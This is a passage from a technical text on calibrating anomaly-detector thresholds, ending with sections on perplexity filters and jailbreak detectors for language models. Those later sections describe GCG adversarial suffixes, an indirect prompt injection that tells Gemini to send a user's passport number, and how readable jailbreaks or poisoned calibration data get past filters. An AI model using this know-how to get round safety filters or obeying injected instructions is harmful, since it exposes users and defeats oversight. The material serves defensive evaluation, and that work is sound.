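Bates and colleagues provide a correction that holds for every target FPR a at once, so the operator can choose a after seeing the scores. They find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is below bᵢ for every i. The correction replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, flagging inputs whose corrected p-value is at most a gives an FPR of at most a, for every a.

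With n = 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. A detector with a 0.1% target would need about 4,600 calibration inputs to flag anything with this correction, about 2,300 with the correction for a single fixed target, and 999 with no correction.

### What exchangeability requires

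The rank argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new normal input would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

Training inputs are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the model has seen them and has not seen the new input. Their scores therefore tend to be too low, and using more of them makes the threshold more precise without removing the bias. In the extreme case of a kernel density estimate with a very narrow bandwidth, every new normal input gets the smallest possible p-value and raises an alarm. When normal data are too scarce to set many aside for calibration, the operator can divide them into parts and hold out each part in turn, so that every input gets a score from a model fitted without it (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection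 in Python*). This rotation has weaker guarantees than a single split.

Thresholds computed from training scores are nevertheless common. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on time series, lists two such thresholds among the standard rules, an upper quantile of the training scores and the mean score plus k standard deviations. A further problem with the second rule is that its FPR depends on the shape of the score distribution. With k = 3, the FPR would be 0.13% if the scores followed a bell curve. Negative log-likelihoods of standard normal inputs do not, and the same rule gives them an FPR of 2.2%.

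Inputs the model has never seen can also violate exchangeability. Hennhöfer and colleagues give the example of measurements ordered in time or space, where neighbouring values resemble each other. Segments from the same patient also resembled each other in Bomatter and Gouk's brain recordings. An operator who calibrates on one kind of traffic and deploys on another has no guarantee either.

Araz and Spannowsky found a severe case in public particle physics data. Physicists look for a new particle as an excess of events near one mass, and they calibrate on events at neighbouring masses. The anomaly score was correlated with mass, so ordinary events inside the search window got p-values that were too small. Taken at face value, these p-values amounted to an excess of about 46 standard deviations, although no new particle was involved and physicists conventionally claim a discovery at five.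 Reweighting the calibration events removed the false excess.

An operator can check for such failures by computing p-values for fresh inputs known to be normal. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and too many small ones mean that the FPR is above its target. The inputs must come from where the detector will run, because more inputs from the calibration source would pass the check even if the FPR were too high in deployment.

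### Thresholds from a handful of images

Factories often have only a few photographs of good items when they start inspecting a new product. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied thresholds computed from one to eight such images. Their score measures how far an image's features lie from a low-dimensional space fitted to the good images. With four images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so no image can be flagged at a target false-alarm rate below 20%. With eight images, the limit is 11.1%.

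The false positive rate (FPR) can exceed even a 20% target when the test images differ from the calibration images. Thai and Nguyen calibrated on four clean images per product and added faint noise to the test images. In their worst result, the detector flagged 34.1% of the normal images in MVTec, a benchmark with 15 categories of objects and textures. On a second benchmark under the same conditions, the FPR was below its target.

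A factory might instead calibrate on its many images of older products. The guarantee would then have to cover a new category of product, and the relevant sample size is the number of categories, however many images each one has. Suppose a share a of all categories raise an alarm on every normal image and the rest never do. The average FPR is a, but the chance that n randomly chosen categories show no false alarms is (1 − a)ⁿ. To rule out such a case with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

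n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − a)

This gives at least 14 categories for a target of 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. A 1% target would take 299. These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if no normal image in any category raises an alarm. They apply to any fixed rule that uses only the error rates of independent categories and makes no assumption about how those rates are distributed.

Thai and Nguyen had only three or four categories left for this final check, after using the others to choose candidate thresholds. In all 960 configurations they tried, their procedure set the p-value threshold to zero, so it never flagged anything. The configurations share the same shortage of categories, so they are not 960 separate pieces of evidence. When Thai and Nguyen counted images as the independent units, the procedure found a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases, but the guarantee then covered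 only a mixture of the old categories.

### Anomalies among the calibration inputs

Calibration data from a working system may contain anomalies that nobody has noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that this usually makes the detector flag too little. With n₀ normal inputs and n₁ anomalies in the calibration set,

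FPR ≤ a − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) (1 − a − F)

where F is the average share of the calibration anomalies that score at or below the threshold. The FPR stays under its target if F is less than 1 − a, or in other words if the anomalies in the calibration set exceed the threshold more often than a share a of the time. Any detector that ranks anomalies better than chance at that threshold should meet this condition.

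Bashari and colleagues tested this on shuttle, a public table of 58,000 rows with nine measurements each. They used a target false-alarm rate of 2% and 2,500 calibration rows, of which 3% were anomalies in the standard setting. The threshold is then the 50th-highest calibration score, but the calibration set contains 75 anomalies. If a detector scored every anomaly above every normal row, the threshold would fall among the anomalies' scores. The detector would raise almost no false alarms but would catch only about two-thirds of new anomalies. With a clean calibration set, it would catch them all.

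Their actual detector was an isolation forest, which scores a row by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the other rows. Its false positive rate was below 2% and fell as they added anomalies to the data.

Removing the highest calibration scores without checking them also discards some scores from normal inputs, which makes the threshold too low. Bashari and colleagues propose that a person check the 50 highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove only the real anomalies. The table compares these options with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data, SVHN house numbers as the anomalies, 3,000 calibration images and a target FPR of 1%. The score comes from a classifier's outputs and is not a density. Each cell gives the FPR, then the detection rate.

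| Treatment of the calibration set | 1% anomalies | 3% anomalies | 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.8%, 27% | 0.4%, 19% | 0.2%, 14% |
| Highest scores removed unchecked | 1.6%, 43% | 2.5%, 51% | 3.3%, 56% |
| 50 highest scores checked | 1.0%, 32% | 0.9%, 31% | 0.7%, 26% |
| All anomalies removed | 1.0%, 32% | 1.0%, 32% | 0.9%, 30% |

When 5% of the calibration set was contaminated and left untreated, the detector lost more than half of its detections. Unchecked removal caught the most house numbers, but only because it lowered the threshold, which raised the FPR to more than three times the intended level.

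Bashari and colleagues exclude adversarial contamination from their conclusion. An attacker could plant calibration inputs with unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold and raise the FPR. Their formula still limits this increase, because in the worst case F is 1 and the bound becomes a(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). With a 2% target and 75 planted inputs among 2,500, the average FPR could rise to at most 2.06%.

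Planting inputs with high scores would do far more harm. Fifty planted inputs with extreme scores would fill the top 50 places in the same calibration set, so the detector would flag only inputs with scores at least as extreme. The FPR would fall to almost zero, and most anomalies would go unflagged.

### Extrapolating beyond the highest score

An operator with 1,000 calibration inputs who wants an FPR of 0.01% cannot set the threshold by rank, because that would require at least 9,999 inputs. The operator can instead extrapolate using extreme-value theory. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape γ. The approximation improves as u rises.

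The peaks-over-threshold method sets u at a high quantile of the scores, fits σ and γ to the N scores above it, and computes the final threshold as

t = u + (σ/γ) [(N/(na))^γ − 1]

When γ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes t = u + σ log(N/(na)). In 2017, Siffer and colleagues adapted the method to streaming data, including data that drift over time, according to *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021). The operator chooses only the tolerated false-alarm probability and the starting level.

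In the standard normal example, with n = 1,000, a = 0.01%, and u set so that 50 scores lie above it, the average excess over u is about 0.87 nats. Assuming an exponential tail, the threshold is 0.87 × log 500, or 5.4 nats, above u. The detector then flags inputs more than 3.83 from zero, and its FPR is 0.013%, close to the target. But an average of only 50 excesses is uncertain by about 15%. Underestimating it by that much would raise the FPR to about 0.03%, and overestimating it by that much would lower the FPR to about 0.005%.

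Estimating the shape adds more uncertainty. An estimate of γ = 0.2 would not be an unusual error with 50 excesses. If the scale stayed the same, the detector would then flag only inputs more than 5.03 from zero, and its detection rate for anomalies from N(4, 1) would fall from 57% to 15%.

*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* notes that a high u leaves few excesses and a noisy fit, while a low u biases the fit by including scores that do not belong to the tail. The fit can also fail, as in the experiments of *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024), where the Pareto parameters could not be computed for some detectors.

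Extrapolation replaces the guarantee with an assumption about the tail. The operator cannot easily check this assumption, because measuring an FPR of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of normal inputs, and an operator with that many could set the threshold by rank instead. Extrapolation may still be the better choice when the alternative is a detector that never flags anything.

### Several detectors and many inputs

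Operators often run several detectors and flag an input if any of them flags it. If each of k detectors has an FPR of a, the combined FPR is at most ka. It reaches ka only if no two detectors raise a false alarm on the same input. If the detectors are independent, the combined FPR is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, or 14.3% for three detectors with an FPR of 5% each.

Dividing the target FPR among the detectors keeps the total FPR within the target. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, combine three signals to detect attacks on language models that write by filling in masked words. They set each signal's threshold for an FPR of a/3, so the total cannot exceed a even if the false alarms never overlap. If they do overlap, the thresholds are stricter than necessary, and the detectors miss some attacks they could have caught. The operator can avoid this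 by calibrating a single combined score, as Bomatter and colleagues did with their two noise statistics.

A reviewer who has to look at every alarm will care more about the false discovery rate (FDR) than the FPR. The FDR is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal, while the FPR is the share of normal inputs that are flagged. The service described earlier has an FPR of only 1%, but about 10,000 of its 10,092 daily alarms, or 99%, are false.

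The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR for a batch of m inputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target FDR. It flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, they tend to be too high or too low together, which invalidates some procedures. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the FDR at or below q, though again only on average over calibration sets. When Hennhöfer and colleagues ran it on the shuttle dataset with 1,000 calibration rows and a target FDR of 20%, 18% of the flagged rows were normal and the detection rate was 99%.

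The procedure may need far more calibration data than a simple threshold does. To flag 100 of a million inputs at an FDR of 10%, it needs those inputs to have p-values of at most 100 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 0.00001. Conformal p-values can be that small only with at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

Bates and colleagues also measured how much this procedure loses when combined with their correction for unlucky calibration sets. They used isolation forests, up to 2,000 calibration inputs, a target FDR of 20%, and test sets in which 10% of inputs were anomalies. The FDR columns show the level that the FDR stayed within for 90% of the calibration sets.

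| Data | FDR, uncorrected | FDR, corrected | Detection rate, uncorrected | Detection rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Network intrusions | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The correction removes almost no detections on the shuttle data, where the anomalies are easy to detect. On the handwritten digits it removes more than three-quarters of them, although the uncorrected FDR there was usually not far above 20%. Whether the stronger guarantee is worth the lost detections depends on the consequences of an unlucky calibration set, and Bates and colleagues leave that decision to the operator.

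The shared calibration set causes more trouble in tests of whether a whole batch is normal. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the batch's p-values, so the small error they share accumulates. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and a batch three times as large as the calibration set, the true rate in large samples averages 20.5%, and it exceeds 71% for the worst tenth of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this too. The problem is minor when the batch is much smaller than the calibration set.

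### Why the detection rate has no such guarantee

All of these guarantees apply only to normal inputs. They would hold even for a detector that scored inputs at random, which would flag anomalies no more often than normal inputs. They would also hold for the flows trained on CIFAR-10 that miss nearly all images of house numbers. Calibration controls where the threshold falls among the normal scores, but it cannot improve how the detector ranks anomalies relative to normal inputs.

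Guaranteeing a detection rate requires information about the anomalies. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume that the operator has a clean sample of normal inputs and an unlabelled sample in which a known share α are anomalies. If F₀ and F_m are the shares of the clean and mixed samples that score at or below some value, the corresponding share for the anomalies is

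F_a = (F_m − (1 − α)F₀)/α

The operator can then choose the highest threshold that leaves at most, say, 5% of the anomalies undetected. An upper limit on α is enough if anomalies tend to score higher than normal inputs, but overestimating α lowers the threshold and raises the false positive rate.

The method needs a lot of data because dividing by a small α magnifies every sampling error. Liu and colleagues prove a formula for a sufficient sample size. To get within five percentage points of the intended detection rate with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 315,000 inputs in each sample when 10% of the mixture are anomalies, and about 35 million when 1% are. Smaller samples may be enough in practice.

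The guarantee also requires future anomalies to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. That may be reasonable in Liu and colleagues' example, where the anomalies are insects of an unfamiliar species in a river survey. An adaptive attacker violates this requirement by changing the attacks in response to the threshold.

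## Perplexity filters on prompts to language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated method for finding jailbreaks. It searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that stops the model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. These suffixes usually look like gibberish. Ordinary users rarely type gibberish, so a filter that flags unlikely text seemed a promising defence.

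### A likelihood averaged over tokens

Because a text's negative log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, long prompts tend to score higher than short ones. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens. If the average is 3 nats per token, the perplexity is e³, or about 20, so the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the counterpart for text of bits per dimension for images.

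Among prompts of the same length, ranking by perplexity is equivalent to ranking by likelihood. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a perplexity threshold is therefore the best possible rule against attacks that are uniformly random token strings. GCG suffixes look somewhat like random strings, but human-written jailbreaks do not.

Strange text can also have a low perplexity. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored harmful requests followed by twenty exclamation marks, the placeholder from which GCG starts its search. These prompts had perplexities below 18, because a model easily predicts the next exclamation mark after seeing several. Image models assign high likelihoods to blank images for much the same reason.

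### How two early filters set their thresholds

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Each model scored its own prompts. One filter used the perplexity of the whole prompt, while the other split the prompt into ten-token windows and used the highest window perplexity.

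Each filter's threshold is the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, before adversarial suffixes are added. The filters therefore let all of these requests through when they have no suffix. They were meant to detect the suffix and leave the model to refuse harmful requests.

Both filters caught essentially all GCG attacks. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of them on one model, and the windowed filter missed none. To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models:

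| Model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

These rates are much higher than the calibration set would suggest. If AlpacaEval prompts were exchangeable with AdvBench prompts, a threshold set at the highest of just 100 calibration scores would give an average false positive rate below 1%. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, while ordinary instructions cover many more subjects and formats. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten ordinary prompts.

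Jain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the filter and looked for suffixes with low perplexity. This attacker nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed one only about 20% of the time, and at that point the suffix worked about as well as no suffix. Informed attackers had defeated most image detectors far more easily. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the difficulty of optimizing over discrete tokens and warned that better optimizers might remove that difficulty.

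Alon and Kamfonas scored every prompt with one small model, GPT-2. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and added 79 human-written jailbreaks. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, questions about passages of text, and requests for Python code. Nearly 90% of the GCG attacks had a perplexity above 1,000.

The threshold was set at 997 to maximize the F2 score. This score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and gives more weight to the detection rate. Unlike a quantile of normal scores, a threshold chosen this way depends on which attacks are in the data and how common they are.

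Alon and Kamfonas also trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. Their published F2 scores and counts imply roughly these rates on the test data, if neither simple threshold flagged a human-written jailbreak:

| Rule | Detection rate, GCG attacks | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 98–100% | 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 91–94% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 99% | 0.004% |

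The classifier's false positive rate was about one in 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

Alon and Kamfonas identified false positives as the main weakness of a simple threshold, although its false positive rate in the table looks low. Two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one dataset of instructions, so the average rate can hide high rates for some users. The ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were mostly single words or short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that data reflecting real use would be better.

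A single typo can raise a prompt's perplexity above the threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

Such jumps are possible because an average over few tokens is unstable. Suppose the tokens of ordinary text are independent and average 3 nats each, with a standard deviation of 3 nats. A perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to an average of 6.9 nats, which is only 2.9 standard errors above the mean for a prompt of five tokens but 18 for one of 200. The classifier can use this difference because a GCG attack contains a whole request plus a suffix, so it is never very short, and a short prompt with a high perplexity is probably harmless.

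Perplexity is undefined for a prompt of a single token, such as "Yes" or "Continue", because there is no earlier token from which to predict it. An operator has to decide separately how the filter should handle such prompts.

### Dilution in long prompts

Averaging makes short prompts look too suspicious and can hide an attack in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each and an attacker appends 20 unusual ones at 9 nats each. The average rises from 3 to (180 × 3 + 20 × 9)/200 = 3.6 nats, so the perplexity rises only from 20 to 37. A ten-token window inside the suffix averages 9 nats, which is a perplexity of about 8,100.

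The table shows how the same suffix affects prompts of other lengths:

| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,097 | 8,100 |
| 20 | 403 | 8,100 |
| 60 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 180 | 37 | 8,100 |
| 980 | 23 | 8,100 |

A whole-prompt threshold of 1,000 would catch this suffix only if at most ten ordinary tokens came before it. Alon and Kamfonas's detection rate is therefore high partly because their attacks added suffixes to short requests. The same suffix at the end of a long pasted document would barely change the prompt's perplexity.

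Windows avoid this dilution if they are not much longer than the suffix, but a very short window has the same unstable average as a short prompt. In Jain and colleagues' tests with suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, a window of 10 tokens worked best on average.

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* presents a method that doesn't require choosing a window size. It compares each token's probability under a language model with its probability under a uniform distribution, then looks for contiguous runs of tokens that are more probable under the uniform distribution. This is a likelihood ratio with random text as the alternative, and it also shows where in the prompt the suspicious part begins.

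### Why windows flag more long prompts

A windowed filter flags a prompt if any one of its windows exceeds the threshold, so false alarms accumulate over windows as they do over several detectors. If each window of ordinary text has an independent probability q of a false flag, a prompt with m windows has an FPR of 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ:

| Windows in the prompt | FPR of the prompt if q = 0.1% | q needed for an FPR of 1% |
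|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.020% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.0050% |

With windows of ten tokens, the first row describes a prompt of 100 tokens and the last row a prompt of 2,000. An operator who calibrates on short questions could meet a 1% target exactly and then, with the same detector and threshold, flag 18% of users who paste in a report, even if the report's text is no more unusual than the questions.

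Windows from the same prompt are not independent. A prompt containing code is likely to have many odd windows, so the false flags fall in fewer prompts and the FPR grows more slowly than the formula gives. The FPR still cannot fall as a prompt gets longer, because adding windows never lowers the maximum.

Jain and colleagues calibrated their threshold on the highest window score in each prompt. This accounts for the dependence between windows in the same prompt, but not for differences in prompt length. If half the calibration prompts have 10 windows and half have 200, a threshold with an overall false positive rate of 1% flags about 0.1% of the short prompts and 1.9% of the long ones. The overall rate will rise if users start writing longer prompts.

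Using separate thresholds for different ranges of length would remove most of this unfairness. Each range would then need its own calibration sample of about 10,000 prompts to estimate a 1% FPR to within about a tenth of its value, by the rank argument in the previous section.

### Counting pairs of tokens

A perplexity threshold applies only to the model used to compute the perplexity. Models differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens, so a perplexity of 1,000 under GPT-2 has no fixed equivalent under Vicuna. This makes it hard to compare attacks tested against different filters.

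Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, addressed this problem by replacing the neural network with word counts. Their bigram model estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

p(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The filter uses counts from a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection. It moves an eight-token window along the prompt one token at a time and rejects the prompt if any window has a perplexity above 38,276. This threshold was chosen so that 99.9% of validation text would pass.

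The threshold is equivalent to an average of 10.6 nats per token. It is much higher than the thresholds for GPT-2 because a model that sees only one previous token predicts poorly, and because an average over eight tokens varies a lot. An operator can also trace each rejection to pairs of tokens that rarely occur together, which is not possible with a neural network's perplexity.

Of the three ways to set a threshold described so far, only this one starts from a tolerated rate of false alarms. Jain and colleagues' rule depends on the prompt with the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests, and Alon and Kamfonas's requires examples of attacks. But the 99.9% applies only to text that resembles the validation text in kind and length. Attackers who took the n-gram filter into account still succeeded, though less often than when there was no filter.

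### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters against a different kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. In their tests on Gemini 1.5, a user asked the model to summarize an e-mail that contained instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

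The filter scored only the e-mail. Its threshold was set for a false positive rate of about 1% on harmless e-mails, and it was tested on instructions generated by three automated methods. One method produced strings of seemingly random tokens, while the other two produced readable English. None of the attacks was adapted to the filter.

On two versions of Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 75% and 69% of the unreadable attacks, but none of the readable ones. The 75% and 69% figures are imprecise. The 69% is exactly 68.75%, or 11 out of 16, which suggests that the test may have used as few as 16 attacks, and its 95% confidence interval would then be 44% to 86%. The filter's failure on readable attacks is easier to interpret, because readable instructions have no burst of unlikely tokens to detect.

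Shi and colleagues also varied the window size and found that 20 tokens worked best in their data. At that size, the filter caught 81% of unreadable attacks with no false positives, and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

The results on Gemini 2.0 look much worse, even for unreadable attacks. In these tests, the attacker hid the instructions in a calendar invitation instead of an e-mail. With the threshold again set for an FPR of 1%, the most successful attack from each method got past both the filter and the model in these shares of test conversations:

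| Attack method | Made without regard to the filter | Made with the filter in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable tokens (Beam Search) | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Readable text (Actor Critic) | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Readable text (TAP) | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The 97.8% does not necessarily contradict the earlier detection rates, because Shi and colleagues reported only the best attack that each method found. The filter scores only the retrieved text, not the rest of the conversation, so it gives the same result for a given attack every time. An attacker needs only one successful attack, and a filter could catch most attacks but still miss one that works nearly every time.

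An attacker who knows about the filter could always use the attacks from the first column, so the lower figures in two rows of the last column do not show that this knowledge hurts the attacker. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter made the automated search harder without making the system safer. They also described an FPR of 1% as high, which suggests that a production system would need a threshold with a lower FPR and would catch even fewer attacks.

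They warned that a single threshold or window size may not suit every subject, because code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity. They measured the 1% false-positive rate for Gemini 1.5 on e-mails, and that rate could be much higher on a programmer's messages. Lowering the filter's sensitivity enough to let code through would also let more unreadable attacks through, unless the operator uses a separate threshold for code.

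### An audit with no detections

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) is an audit devoted to human-written jailbreaks, which were a small part of Alon and Kamfonas's data. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. The prompts were written in ordinary language, with no gibberish suffix, and used techniques such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Pratap and colleagues ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and applied a perplexity filter with a ten-token sliding window at five thresholds.

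This gave 100 × 6 × 5 = 3,000 records. The perplexity filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered out 803 records, but none of their perplexity scores exceeded the threshold either.

The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, so they are not independent trials. If those prompts were a random sample of public jailbreaks, zero detections would still put the true detection rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The filter missed every prompt even though the attackers did not know about it and nobody had adapted the prompts, which were already circulating.

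Pratap and colleagues argue that no threshold could fix this, because the attacks scored at or below the range of ordinary text. This agrees with what Alon and Kamfonas found for human-written jailbreaks. The audit did not measure the filter's FPR on harmless prompts, so the missed detections cannot be compared with false alarms.

The models' training mattered far more than the filter. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, and the other two complied with 24 and 56.

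An attacker who knows about the filter can also write fluent text to evade it, so the filter's success against gibberish is weak evidence that it would stop such an attacker. Jain and colleagues had hoped that language models would be harder to attack than image models because optimizing text takes a lot of computation. But Shi and colleagues could produce a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10, and two of their three methods wrote readable text.

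### What the filter is still good for

A perplexity filter can still catch copied or automatically generated gibberish with little computation. A language model already computes token probabilities when it processes a prompt, so the filter may add hardly any work. A separate model as small as GPT-2 was enough to detect GCG suffixes.

The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens to flagged prompts. At Jain and colleagues' average false positive rate of 6.3%, a service that blocks flagged prompts would turn away 63,000 of every million ordinary ones. Sending flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check would delay those users instead of refusing them. Jain and colleagues recommended this approach, along with looking for accounts that repeatedly send suspicious prompts.

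NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, recommends perplexity heuristics as a fast, inexpensive alternative to having a language model check every prompt. The evidence from Gemini and the 2026 audit supports using them alongside such a check but not in place of it. A readable attack passes the filter as easily as an ordinary question, so low perplexity should never exempt a prompt from other safeguards.

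NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity heuristics. One scores the beginning and end of a prompt, where an attacker might attach a prefix or suffix. The other, "length per perplexity", divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and has a listed threshold of 89.79. Long, fluent text scores high. A prompt of length 2,000 scores 100 if its perplexity is 20, but only 2 if its perplexity is 1,000. This score may catch long role-play jailbreaks that an ordinary perplexity filter misses, but a long, well-written document could score just as high.

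Operators should check any fixed threshold of this kind on their own prompts, measuring false positive rates separately for short prompts, long prompts and code. Curated prompts may not be representative enough for this, so *Beyond AUROC* (2026) also calibrates jailbreak detectors on prompts from real users.

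## Jailbreak detectors calibrated on curated prompts and run on real users' prompts

A perplexity filter uses only the text of a prompt. Newer jailbreak detectors use the language model's internal activity as it processes the prompt, but most still compare a score with a threshold computed from normal prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested whether a threshold computed from curated normal prompts still works on real users' prompts. They ran five detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

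### Five scores, one of them a likelihood

Windowed perplexity is the only likelihood among the five scores. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) is an anomaly score that does not estimate a density. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built it on a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. It scores a new prompt in three steps:

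1. At each layer of the language model, MTK takes the prompt's hidden state (the numbers that represent the prompt at that layer) and sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by distance from it.
2. It averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless references in that list.
3. An isolation forest fitted to harmless prompts scores how unusual the sequence of averages is across the layers.

If m_j harmful references are closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest harmless one, that harmless reference is in position j + m_j. The average over the k nearest is therefore

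r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ m_j

With k = 10, the lowest possible value is 5.5, when the ten nearest references are all harmless. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expected ordinary prompts to stay near harmless references in every layer, and jailbreaks to start near harmful ones and move away from them in later layers.

The other three scores measure resemblance to something harmful, so they are neither likelihoods nor anomaly scores. HiddenDetect compares hidden states with a direction associated with refusals. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known unsafe prompts. The last is a linear probe, a logistic regression that Tehabsim and colleagues trained on the hidden states of MTK's reference prompts. All five scores need a threshold, so calibrating on the wrong prompts can give any of them a bad one.

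### Thresholds from Dolly, prompts from users

Tehabsim and colleagues computed each threshold for a target FPR of 5%, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of real users' messages to chatbots.

MTK's FPR was close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts but 12% to 27% on ToxicChat, depending on the language model. Windowed perplexity flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts, the linear probe 12% to 20%, GradSafe 8% to 30% and HiddenDetect 3% to 10%. On both ToxicChat and WildChat, the FPR exceeded its target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

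With only 200 calibration prompts, the FPR has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points under the Beta law, and measuring it on 500 prompts adds about 1 point of noise. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly and user prompts were exchangeable, the measured rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 rates were above 9%, and most combinations stayed above the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons.

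They also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly sample. The false positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered, not just their number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks do not explain the false alarms.

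Dolly had an additional flaw as calibration data for MTK and the linear probe, because 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts also came from it. The calibration prompts were different ones, but they still scored lower than user prompts. This is a milder version of calibrating on training data. The shared source can't fully explain the missed targets, since perplexity uses no reference prompts and still missed its target on all four models. Users' code, typing errors and long pasted texts are plausible causes, but the study did not break down false alarms by type of prompt.

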